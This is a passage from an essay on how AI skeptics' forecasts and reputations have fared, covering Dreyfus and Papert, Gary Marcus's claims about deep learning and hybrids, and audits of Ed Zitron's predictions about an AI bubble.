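Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, was not satisfied with that answer. He argued that if Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus was wrong to think such developments needed a new kind of computer. If it wasn't significant because it fell short of the world championship, Dreyfus was only denying that computers could be superhuman, and had no reason to call researchers deluded for aiming at ordinary human ability.

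Papert's best argument was about computing power. He estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering:

Chess: 30⁶ = 729,000,000 sequences

Checkers: 7⁶ = 117,649 sequences

Chess needs about 6,200 times as much work, a large difference but only one of degree. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times more powerful might do. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran the 1957 chess program. Deep Blue eventually won by searching enormous numbers of positions, with little of the human insight that Dreyfus had thought necessary.

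### Enemies at MIT and readers elsewhere

Papert's memo was also rude. He called Dreyfus's discussion irresponsible, said that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong", and compared his conclusions to those of a maiden aunt. Dreyfus later said that AI researchers at MIT had shunned him. The memo doesn't confirm the details of his account, but it shows how angry a leading member of the laboratory was.

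The anger had more than one cause. Dreyfus had accused Simon and his colleagues of misleading people about their chess program, and had said their field produced "intellectual smog". Papert thought these charges were false and close to defamatory. He noted that Simon and Newell had themselves published many of the difficulties Dreyfus used against them. He also said he didn't care whether Dreyfus believed machines would play chess. He cared that people praised such poor arguments because they liked the conclusion. If Papert meant this, much of the hostility was a response to the accusations and the quality of the reasoning, and Dreyfus might have avoided it by forecasting stagnation more politely.

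Papert's complaint also shows that Dreyfus had admirers from the beginning. The New Yorker had repeated his story of a ten-year-old who beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, and the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had called his analysis penetrating.

Dreyfus's career did not suffer much in the long run. He became a professor of philosophy at Berkeley, and he and his brother wrote about AI for the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. MIT Press published *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of the book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions as valid but found three serious faults. Haigh says that AI researchers became more interested in how to represent knowledge in the 1970s partly in response to critics such as Dreyfus.

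Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, but after reading the 1965 paper he decided Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's stronger claim has since held up much less well. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, told students that neural networks now outperform people in three of the four areas Dreyfus had called stagnant, the exception being problem solving. Even that exception looks doubtful after AI's results in mathematics in 2025 and 2026.

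These networks fit part of Dreyfus's argument, because they learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. But they run on digital computers, which he had said would not be enough. Muehlhauser suggests that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer" he often meant one using the programming methods of the 1960s. Dreyfus was mostly right on that reading but wrong on the literal one. His admirers can choose the more favorable reading, much as Simon chose to overlook a 30-year delay. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Constructing Modern Knowledge complains that people now cite Dreyfus as a prophet who suffered for telling the truth.

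### Comparing the optimists with Dreyfus

Like Musk and Kurzweil, Simon, Newell and Minsky had reputations that did not rest only on their forecasts. By 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work on logic. Dreyfus had no comparable work in computing, but his reputation came from philosophy, where losing a chess game to a machine mattered much less. Less accomplished researchers who made the same promises as Simon may have fared worse.

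Other skeptics did not share Dreyfus's troubles. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation in the early 1960s was probably stronger than Simon's or Minsky's, and he mentions no harm to it from Shannon's doubts. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's hopes for computers by asking whether he would live to see them realized. Muehlhauser reports no penalty for Pierce either. Lighthill, as much an outsider to AI as Dreyfus, went on to run University College London from 1979 to 1989, according to WeAreSTS's *Should research into artificial intelligence be stopped?*. Dreyfus differed from these men more in accusing named researchers than in doubting AI.

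Everyone who predicted in the 1960s that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades was wrong, so Simon can't be compared with an optimist who was right. Nobody can tell whether he would have won more honors, or kept more of his laboratory's funding, if his predictions had come true. The skeptics, by contrast, were right about human-level AI for decades, so the hostility that Dreyfus met in the 1960s can't have been a penalty for being wrong about it.

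## Deep learning's academic skeptics after large language models

For decades, academics who doubted AI could point out that no machine held a conversation or wrote a decent paragraph. Large language models (LLMs), deep learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text to produce language, can do both. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics, had to respond publicly to this change. He is a professor emeritus at New York University who has studied how children learn language, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. People still argue about whether LLMs proved him wrong.

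### What Marcus claimed

Marcus's doubts go back at least to a 1998 experiment, which he described in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones. The networks could then copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0 (6 is 110, and 7 is 111), so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation (filling in between known examples) and bad at extrapolation (going beyond them).

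Twenty years later, Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten concerns about the technique, among them that it needed too much data, coped badly with small changes to a task, and had no natural way to represent the structure of a sentence. One of his examples was an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can say at once whether they have one, but deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He wanted researchers to add other techniques to it and didn't expect it to disappear.

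The wall returned in March 2022, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Marcus's target was scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. His essay made several claims, some much bolder than others:

- The title said that deep learning was hitting a wall already.
- The text was more cautious and said that "we may already be running into scaling limits".
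- The "scaling laws" that described how LLMs improved as they grew were only observations, and might not hold forever.
- Larger models were better at predicting words, but Marcus did not think this amounted to understanding.
- The best way forward was a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Such hybrids are also called neurosymbolic.

None of these claims had a date, but Marcus gave examples of what LLMs got wrong at the time. In one, he and a colleague had given OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally poured a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

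### Ridicule before the results

Leading figures in AI mocked the essay. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. In June 2024, Elon Musk was still sharing a meme about the supposed wall. Marcus later said in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that his campaign against scaling "nearly cost me my career".

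Altman criticized Marcus in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so his remark can't have been a penalty for a failed forecast. Like Dreyfus, Marcus suffered for his opinion and the way he expressed it, whether or not he was right.

About 20 months after the essay, Marcus argued in his newsletter that Altman had moved closer to his view by saying that AGI would need another breakthrough. One reader replied that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022, since GPT-4 was a significant advance over GPT-3. The reader found it easier to defend the claim that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but considered it weak because "it does not specify the distance to the wall". Marcus answered that people should reread the original essay, since none of the problems it described had a robust solution.

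Marcus was right that LLMs still made things up and reasoned badly. But a technology can improve enormously and still have its characteristic faults, and most people who saw "hitting a wall" in his title would reasonably have expected deep learning to stop improving.

### Which claims failed and which held

Marcus has made so many claims that his admirers and critics can both find plenty of evidence for their views of him. The table covers some of the most important claims.

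| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | 2022 | GPT-4 came a year later, followed by AI that solved open problems in mathematics | Failed |
| Deep learning "may" be running into scaling limits | 2022 | The claim had no deadline or measure | Too loose to score |
| Scaling LLMs alone won't produce AGI | 2022 | No AGI by a demanding definition, but companies also stopped relying on scaling alone | Not refuted, and hard to test |
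| Hybrid AI is the best way forward | 2022 | Successful systems use conventional code, which may or may not make them hybrids | Too loose to score |
| OpenAI might struggle to raise another large sum | Before late 2024 | It raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion | Failed, as Marcus says himself |
| No AGI by the end of 2025 | Start of 2025 | None by a demanding definition | Held |
| LLMs will still make things up and reason badly in 2025 | Start of 2025 | They did | Held |
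| Large advances by AI in mathematics are "pure fantasy" | July 2025 | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 | Failed |

The mistake about mathematics is the most surprising, because Marcus had already explained why AI might do well there. In February 2025 he wrote that companies were showing off their new reasoning systems on mathematics and coding, probably because they could generate large amounts of verified training data in those subjects. He doubted that this method would work as well in the messier real world. His argument was a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics than elsewhere, yet five months later he dismissed Schmidt's forecast of that. A reader of his newsletter had made a better forecast in 2023, suggesting that theorem proving was ripe for breakthroughs that combined deep learning with older techniques.

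Some of the concerns from 2018 also look weaker now. A chatbot can give sensible answers about a schmister once it is given the definition. But the chatbot first had to learn from far more text than a person could ever read, so Marcus's complaint about data is still partly valid.

Marcus's own verdict on the 2022 essay has become more favorable. In early 2025, he conceded in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he hadn't anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from online sources, might work. He called the essay "bang on" in most other respects. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the substance "100% correct". He argued that people misremember the essay, which he said was about whether scaling alone would lead to AGI, not about AI's upper limits.

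He has a point. He wrote in the essay that he finally felt some optimism about AI, which doesn't fit a forecast that AI will stagnate. But he also wrote that deep learning was perhaps "already approaching a point of diminishing returns". That was a claim about the near future of the technology everyone was using, and the title made it sound certain.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus has published a numbered list of forecasts with a deadline, which few skeptics do. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* contains 17 predictions marked high confidence, six medium and two low. When the year ended, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

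He didn't attach probabilities, so there is no Brier score to calculate. If "high confidence" meant 90%, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to get about 15 right:

17 × 0.90 = 15.3

By his own count, then, he did about as well as he should have. It is harder to judge how difficult the predictions were. In nearly all of them, he predicted that something would continue or that some great change would not happen. For example, he predicted that copyright lawsuits would go on, the United States would have little AI regulation, driverless cars would operate in a modest number of cities, and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Someone following the rule on Alexander's rock, and so always predicting that little would change, could have made most of these forecasts.

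A few of Marcus's predictions contradicted prominent people. He named Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had expected AI to overtake radiologists. Marcus deserves more credit for these predictions than for predicting the lawsuits. He also bet money on AI's limits against the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Another veteran skeptic, Rodney Brooks, keeps a public scorecard of his own forecasts.

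Like Kurzweil, Marcus graded his own predictions, and others don't always agree with his grades. He judged seven core predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", including one that many companies would produce models at about the level of GPT-4. One critic counted more than 20 such models, well outside the range Marcus had given, and thought he had underestimated progress. Another agreed with Marcus on nearly everything, since 2024 had ended without a GPT-5. Marcus gave himself only partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment, a prediction he called overstated.

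Marcus's forecasts for 2026 were riskier. He said there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that a backlash against AI would grow. He also said people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, which looks doubtful because investment in AI infrastructure kept rising in 2026. He expected to do worse than the year before because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

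### Does Claude Code prove him right?

Marcus's main defense in 2026 is that the industry has quietly taken his advice. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The leak exposed the harness, but not the AI model itself. The harness is the ordinary software that reads the model's requests, carries them out and controls what information the model receives.

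In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes a 3,167-line file at the center of Claude Code's leaked source code. Much of the file consists of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized the method instantly. He attributes Claude Code's success to combining a language model with symbolic rules, not to scaling, and calls it a "massive vindication" of what he has recommended for 25 years.

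Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column by someone who builds AI systems for companies, tests the argument and finds it about half right. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to give every answer in an exact format. The model scored 93% on the company's test, and reached 100% only after OpenAI added a programmed rule that made other formats impossible. Similarly, a customer-service model told never to refund more than $500 will sometimes refund more, but it can't exceed a limit written into the payment software.

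The column also compares scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses games the models have never seen. The organizers run each model twice, once with a minimal harness that is the same for everybody and once with a harness that uses the maker's own memory features:

| | Minimal harness | Adapted harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.3% | 97.7% | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.9% | 99.1% | 35.2 points |

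These gains support Marcus, since the model is identical in each pair. But the best score with the minimal harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, a gain of 80.7 points that came from better models. It is also awkward for his older argument about extrapolation. If neural networks can't go beyond what they have seen, they should do badly on unfamiliar games. (They may have practiced on similar ones, so the scores don't settle the matter.)

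Marcus points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to check some answers while training its R1 model. By his definition, part of the improvement in the models themselves may be neurosymbolic too, so the split between model and harness does not fully separate his explanation from his opponents'.

Whether Marcus's forecast about hybrids came true depends on how "hybrid" is defined. Critics accuse him of retreating from the claim that LLMs are the wrong approach to the much weaker claim that they work better with tools. He can fairly reply that his 2022 essay already counted AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a hybrid. But if AlphaGo qualified, hybrids were already famous when he recommended them, and their later success is less surprising. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the approach a "broad church". All commercial software contains if-then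 rules, so it is hard to imagine an AI product that would count against the forecast.

The leaked code doesn't show what made Claude Code successful either. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop, but the code doesn't include the model, so the figure measures how much software surrounds the model, not how much of the work that software does. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks. Some of the rules apparently made up for weaknesses that later models didn't have, while others do a job that no model should do for itself.

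In a November interview discussed by Infobae, Marcus went further and accused companies of hiding the change from the public. The column rejects this. OpenAI has published an article on "harness engineering", Anthropic has published several, and Amazon and Google DeepMind openly use the word "neurosymbolic". Marcus also dismissed the additions as patches and said that the field has to start over. He can hold both views, because in April he had called neurosymbolic AI only the starting point of a longer journey. But readers may be unsure whether he sees Claude Code as a vindication or as another example of what is wrong with AI.

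### LeCun and Chollet

Other academic skeptics disagree with Marcus's remedy. Scientific American reports that LeCun, while at Meta, called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, thinks that adding a hand-built symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Both can doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI without thinking that Marcus was right, so it would be misleading to judge the skeptics as a single group.

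LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and has since left Meta. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, but there were still no level-5 cars, which could drive anywhere without human help. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do.

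In 2022 LeCun had used driving assistance to mock Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, and now he was using cars as evidence of what AI couldn't do. The two remarks are consistent, because a car can help a driver stay in lane without being able to drive itself. But the argument had moved a long way, since a skeptic in 2026 could accept that AI might prove great theorems while objecting that it couldn't drive everywhere.

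LeCun's reply described the present, so it can't fail the way a forecast can, but people mocked it anyway. One said that driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers more safely than humans could. Another told him, "you sound like I did in 2024", when that user had laughed at ChatGPT for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". But NDTV still called LeCun an AI "Godfather" in its headline, and a few sarcastic replies on X do little harm to a reputation that comes from having helped invent the technology.

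François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test to measure how well AI deals with unfamiliar problems, was expressing doubts about deep learning years before ChatGPT. Marcus's 2018 paper opens with a remark Chollet made in December 2017, while at Google, that deep learning had "entered diminishing returns territory" in areas such as vision and speech. Marcus told Hoffmann that he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in 2022, though he may have meant that he was the first to apply it to LLMs.

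Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeats a later and more provocative claim by Chollet. On a podcast a few months after he co-founded the ARC Prize, he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to LLMs. Nobody can score this claim, because it depends on what researchers would have discovered if OpenAI had acted differently. Afifi-Sabet also says that no LLM has come close to mastering Chollet's benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 scores of November 2026.

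The article calls Chollet's belief "steadfast", but an old interview can't show what he thinks after seeing newer systems. This is a problem for any skeptic who might want to change position, because journalists like sharp quotations and can keep using them long after the evidence has changed, as happened with Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine.

### Who still listens to Marcus

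Marcus's audience has grown while LLMs have improved. He had 50,000 newsletter subscribers at the start of 2025. YesPress' *Gary Marcus*, a promotional profile that credits him with "25+ Years of Being Right," reports more than 103,000 in 2026. Even if that number is accurate, public interest in AI grew quickly over the same period, and he might have gained more readers with a better record on mathematics.

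News organizations haven't dropped him either. PBS News had him as a guest on 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Six days later, Moriarty (2026) called him an AI expert in the Fox Business article *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Talking Points Memo called him "highly respected" in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. CNBC has interviewed him about money, and according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*, he compared OpenAI to WeWork, the office-rental company whose planned share sale fell through. He first made that comparison in 2023 and admitted at the start of 2025 that it had not come true.

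PBS and Fox wanted to hear about danger and regulation. Marcus has a consistent view on this, since he thinks AI is dangerous partly because it is unreliable. He had also testified to the US Senate about AI policy. The broadcasters' invitations fit Hanson's argument, since a producer who needs a clear and well-known critic of AI companies has little reason to check what that critic said about mathematics in 2025.

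Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists react with amazement to warnings from people inside the industry, including a 27-year-old who had just resigned from Anthropic, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". At least one critic, Marcus, did appear on television in the same weeks. But he was there to talk about the danger of AI, and the article's complaint is that the industry chose that subject.

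His standing among researchers is mixed. The magazine of the main American computing society interviewed him at length about his technical views, and a leading AI association published his paper with Belle in March 2026. His central claim also has more support than the mockery suggests. According to Infobae, in a survey of 475 specialists that the same association released in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the advances of the following 18 months, and some may have changed their minds.

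Marcus has received little credit from people in the industry who now agree with him. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said that scaling laws were not physical laws, almost exactly as Marcus had written in 2022. Marcus complains that Nadella and others who later accepted the idea never acknowledged him. If people who mocked him in 2022 didn't apologize when he turned out to be partly right, they probably weren't judging him by his forecasts.

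Other commentators now think the skeptics have lost the argument about capability. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania doubts that AI will soon transform the world, but says that those who expected it to improve very quickly "have clearly been correct". He mentions a long record of people saying that AI would never do things it later did. This is easier for Hanania to concede, because his skepticism is about the economy, than for Marcus, who has made capability the center of his case.

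### Admitting a mistake

Some readers have praised Marcus for persisting. Under his 2023 article about Altman, one wrote that it must feel good "to be proven right", and another congratulated him in similar words after the Claude Code leak. He has admitted smaller errors without obvious harm, saying in his list for 2025 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". But he has never told subscribers that he was wrong to say deep learning was hitting a wall, so nobody knows how many would leave if he did.

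On the optimists' side, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with that forecast. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that Hinton called the forecast "way early" in a June 2026 interview. He said that cheaper and faster readings had led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and spent all his time interpreting images.

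Townhall immediately turned this frank admission against Hinton and others, arguing that if he could be so wrong about a field close to his own, politicians and activists who want to restrict AI must know even less. But the old error didn't make the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* doubt him. When Hinton said on the programme that September that a greater than 10% chance of human extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter, according to Prospect, could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

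Like Matthews, Hinton seems to have lost little by admitting a mistake, but he had a Nobel Prize and a new warning that people wanted to discuss. A skeptic whose income depends on subscribers who distrust AI may be safer redefining an old forecast than withdrawing it.

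## A popular commentator's forecasts checked: Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron earns part of his living from people who distrust the AI industry. He writes a newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, and hosts a weekly podcast, *Better Offline*. He also runs a small public relations firm whose clients include some AI companies, according to Longreads. Unlike Krugman or Hinton, he has no scientific work to support his reputation if his forecasts fail, so he is a better test of whether audiences hold commentators to account.

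By October 2025, Zitron's newsletter had grown to more than 80,000 subscribers and his podcast had reached Spotify's top 20 for technology, according to a WIRED profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). The journalist Kelsey Piper gave the same subscriber figure in April 2026. Neither source includes a 2024 figure, so it is hard to say how fast his audience grew. But he was already in demand by July 2024, when the comedian Adam Conover interviewed him for the video "The A.I. Bubble is Bursting", shared in *How we suffer under big tech's "Rot Economy"* (flabdablet, 2024).

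### The peak of 2024

In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". He said it couldn't do much more than it was already doing and wasn't getting much more efficient. Piper (2026) replies in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* that, by almost every measure, AI improved much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. She adds that GPT-4-level performance now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out.

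Zitron had given reasons for expecting a peak. In *Bubble Trouble*, he called the shortage of training data one of many "near-impossible challenges" for the industry. In another passage from 2024, collected by the Hacker News user simianwords, he saw no sign that the transformer, the design behind LLMs, could do significantly more than it already did. According to Luu, he also thought that the problem of AI making things up had improved as much as it ever would.

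Zitron was wrong about these obstacles as well as the outcome, because companies soon found ways around them. They trained models to reason through a problem before answering, and had coding programs test their work and try again. Luu had noted in 2024 that even a simple loop of testing and retrying produced passable code.

He has also denied that the improvement happened. In December 2024 he said generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year". In a 2026 interview, IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he said models could do basically the same things as a year earlier, though they "might be better at coding". That is a large concession because coding is one of the main things people pay AI companies for.

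### Companies that couldn't grow

In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He said that large technology companies, naming Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu compared this with their reported revenue:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion (up 22%) | $201 billion (up 22%) | $117 billion (up 30%) |
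| Alphabet, Google's parent | $350 billion (up 14%) | $403 billion (up 15%) | $230 billion (up 23%) |
| Microsoft | $262 billion (up 15%) | $305 billion (up 17%) | $173 billion (up 18%) |

Zitron said these three companies didn't know how to grow, but all three then grew faster. Still, a company can keep growing for years after its products start to decline, and Meta's operating profit grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 62% in 2023. Zitron's evidence about Meta included an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, but Luu considers such estimates far too rough to establish a decline.

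Zitron was even more confident about Gemini, Google's AI assistant. He called Google's target of 500 million users by the end of 2025 so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Information reported 650 million monthly users, and Luu puts the eventual figure at 750 million, 50% above the target. People who open Gemini once a month may not value it much, but Zitron's forecast was about the number of users.

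This forecast was also hard to reconcile with his claim about desperation. As the programmer Dennis Snell pointed out to Luu, a company that was forcing AI into all its products could reach almost any number of users it wanted.

Zitron also expected Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to sell cheaply, and he thought even $10 billion was implausible. It sold for $60 billion in 2026.

### A bubble with no date

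Zitron's best-known claim is that AI is a financial bubble. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in August 2026, he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic lose enormous sums and survive on money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are also their suppliers and customers (Shortform, *The Man Who Calls BS on AI*, 2026).

When someone asked Zitron earlier for the latest date the bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". That quarter ended without a crash. Piper links to six other times he said the bubble was about to burst. Luu quotes him as saying that it isn't "super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. Luu also finds that Zitron made fewer dated claims afterward.

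In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron called the *AI 2027* team "cowards" who couldn't commit to a prediction, then set out the conditions he believed would burst the bubble. Conditions can be a good substitute for dates if they are specific enough for other people to check.

A forecast that a bubble will burst is hard to score, even with clear conditions. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 alarmed investors, and on one Monday Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. WNYC's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* introduced him that week as someone who had been warning of a burst for some time. Anyone grading him that Monday might have thought he was right, but spending on AI kept rising.

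Zitron may still turn out to be right about AI companies' finances. Jasper Jackson, an editor who disagrees with him on most questions about AI, wrote in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* in January 2026 that a crash was highly likely. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation about 40 times its annualized revenue. The consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and fall $800 billion short. Jackson saw no contradiction between expecting a crash and calling the technology's progress "impressive and terrifying".

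In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, the interviewer Jon Bateman distinguishes critics of the technology, such as Marcus, from critics of the economics, such as Zitron. Zitron has criticized both. A crash would vindicate his financial warning, though not his Q2 2026 deadline, but AI would still have improved a great deal since 2024. As Piper points out, Pets.com went bankrupt, but the internet still became as important as people had hoped.

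### How Luu chose the predictions

Luu started from a Reddit post that listed Zitron's failed predictions. He worried the list was biased because it came from a forum for people who favor faster AI progress. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, right or wrong, and read or skimmed the articles it linked to. He dropped a prediction if he thought ChatGPT had misread the article. Most of these misreadings would have counted against Zitron.

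He also left out claims that nobody could settle yet, such as one that there would never be progress toward AGI. He excluded statements about the present too, including the one about amber.

Luu excluded one prediction that Zitron's critics had wrongly counted against him in the Reddit post. According to the post, Zitron had said that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction hadn't failed. Luu didn't give Zitron credit for it either, because any company that spends more than it earns must find money or close.

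Counting such safe predictions would badly distort a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to ten bold predictions that all fail, and 99.9% to 90 near-certainties that all come true:

Bold predictions only: 0.99² ≈ 0.980

All 100 predictions: (10 × 0.980 + 90 × 0.001²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.098

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. This forecaster would score much better than that because of the near-certainties, despite being wrong about everything that was in doubt.

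Luu scored the audit alone, plainly despises Zitron's writing, and had been the harshest of Kurzweil's graders. ChatGPT may have over-selected the most disputed claims, which would include the notorious failures. The audit is therefore better evidence that particular forecasts failed than of Zitron's overall error rate.

Luu says his check of Zitron's forecasts almost certainly contains several errors. ChatGPT and Claude found some minor ones before he published it. A reader later persuaded him that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and he changed the entry. But anyone can check the results for Gemini, Cursor and the three companies' revenue without trusting Luu's judgment.

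### From bad business to fraud

Piper focuses more on how Zitron's argument has changed than on scores. In 2024, Zitron quoted companies that had told investors AI was having no effect on their revenue, and he said the technology would have to become much better to pay for itself. Piper also thought a collapse was plausible then. But the technology has since become much better, and by her figures about 30% of Fortune 500 companies now have contracts with a leading AI startup.

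She says that by 2026 Zitron was relying much more on allegations of fraud. OpenAI had reported revenue of $2 billion a month. Zitron said he would bet that the company was counting free usage as sales, but admitted he had no proof. He also asked how Anthropic's monthly revenue could have risen from $700 million in December 2025 to at least $2.3 billion in April.

Piper calls this change "basically an admission" that the economic argument no longer works. That goes too far, since a critic can find new reasons for an old conclusion. But she is right that he should tell readers when his original reasons have failed.

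She also thinks he is neglecting a stronger argument. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of training it before a newer model replaced it. A skeptic could reasonably ask how long investors will cover such losses. Zitron can't easily make that argument, because he dismisses the companies' figures as dishonest.

His other arguments sometimes weaken each other. He says companies are building too many data centers, and also that many of the promised centers aren't getting built. If the second claim is true, overbuilding is less of a problem.

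### What Zitron and his readers reply

Zitron has called for accountability himself. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, he asked for more honesty and emotion in technology writing and advertised a paid edition at $7 a month. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025), he said that financial waste and environmental damage alarmed him but did not cloud his judgment. He also objected to how people treat critics like him. In a Reddit comment that Luu quotes, he said that some people resent his thoroughness, his openness about his feelings, and his rise without a job at an established publication.

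Zitron doesn't seem to have answered Luu or Piper point by point. Vanity Fair asked him one question about his wrong predictions since 2024. According to Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, he brushed it aside by saying he had learned a lot in those two years. In the same interview he said LLMs were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry without "insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn more than three times that, but nobody can say how much of their revenue depends on that financialization, so his estimate is almost impossible to disprove.

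Luu read many online discussions to find out how admirers defend Zitron. Some said critics attack his style and never his arguments, although others in the same discussions had often pointed out specific errors. Other admirers replied that AI enthusiasts are wrong too, or that Zitron is merely early. Some denied that he had ever said LLMs couldn't improve. Heer likewise thinks many people remember Zitron's writing as milder than it is, which would make his failures easier to overlook.

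A Hacker News reader whose comment Tsai reprints offers a better defense of Zitron. This reader expects customers to move to cheaper models, thinks managers push AI on staff without understanding it, and fears an economic crisis if there are too many data centers. All of this could be true even if AI didn't peak in 2024, so someone can value Zitron's financial warnings while ignoring his record on the technology.

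### Who stopped listening

Zitron told WIRED that his attacks on AI had not cost his public relations firm any business. Slate's technology podcast and WNYC's *On the Media* both had him on to discuss the AI bubble.

Some technical readers no longer take Zitron seriously. The programmer Juho Snellman says Zitron's sources often don't support his claims. Timothy B. Lee checked a spreadsheet Zitron had used to cast doubt on Anthropic's revenue, and found that it left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice. A friend of Luu's gave up on an interview in which Zitron denied that models had improved in the past year. But the most popular comments under that interview supported Zitron, and none of the critics controls his income.

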